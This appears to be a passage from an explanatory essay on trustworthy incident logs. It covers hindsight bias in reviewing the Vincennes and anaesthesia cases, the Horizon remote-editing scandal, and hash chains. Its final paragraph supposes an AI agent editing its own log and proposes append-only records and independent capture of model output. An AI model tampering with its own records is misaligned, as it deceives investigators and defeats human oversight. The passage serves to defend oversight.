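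Hindsight is harder to deal with because a good log can make it worse. Anyone who reads a table of the airliner's altitudes sees a steady climb and wonders how the crew could have missed it. But the crew saw those numbers among dozens of others, during a gun battle. Admiral Crowe wrote that a fair judgement required "an emotional and intellectual feel for that picture".

Knowing the outcome affects experts too. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been injured. Some read that the injury was temporary, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points. Before learning what happened, reviewers of a display log should therefore watch it at normal speed, with the whole screen visible, and write down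 what they would have done.

### Who can change the log

A log is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can edit it. For years the British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting system, and those records helped to convict them. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Fujitsu, which ran the system, could change branch accounts remotely without the managers' knowledge.

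One common safeguard is a chain of *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from an entry, and changing a single character of the entry produces a different code. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. The Navy did something similar by hand in 1988, when a courier carried the Vincennes tapes to a laboratory, which signed for them and made copies.

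If an AI agent that can edit files and run commands can also edit its own log, an investigator can't rely on the log to show what the agent did. The agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. A hash proves that nobody has altered an entry since it was written, but the entry may have been false from the start, so separate software that the agent can't control should also record the output as it leaves the model and the screen as the user sees it.
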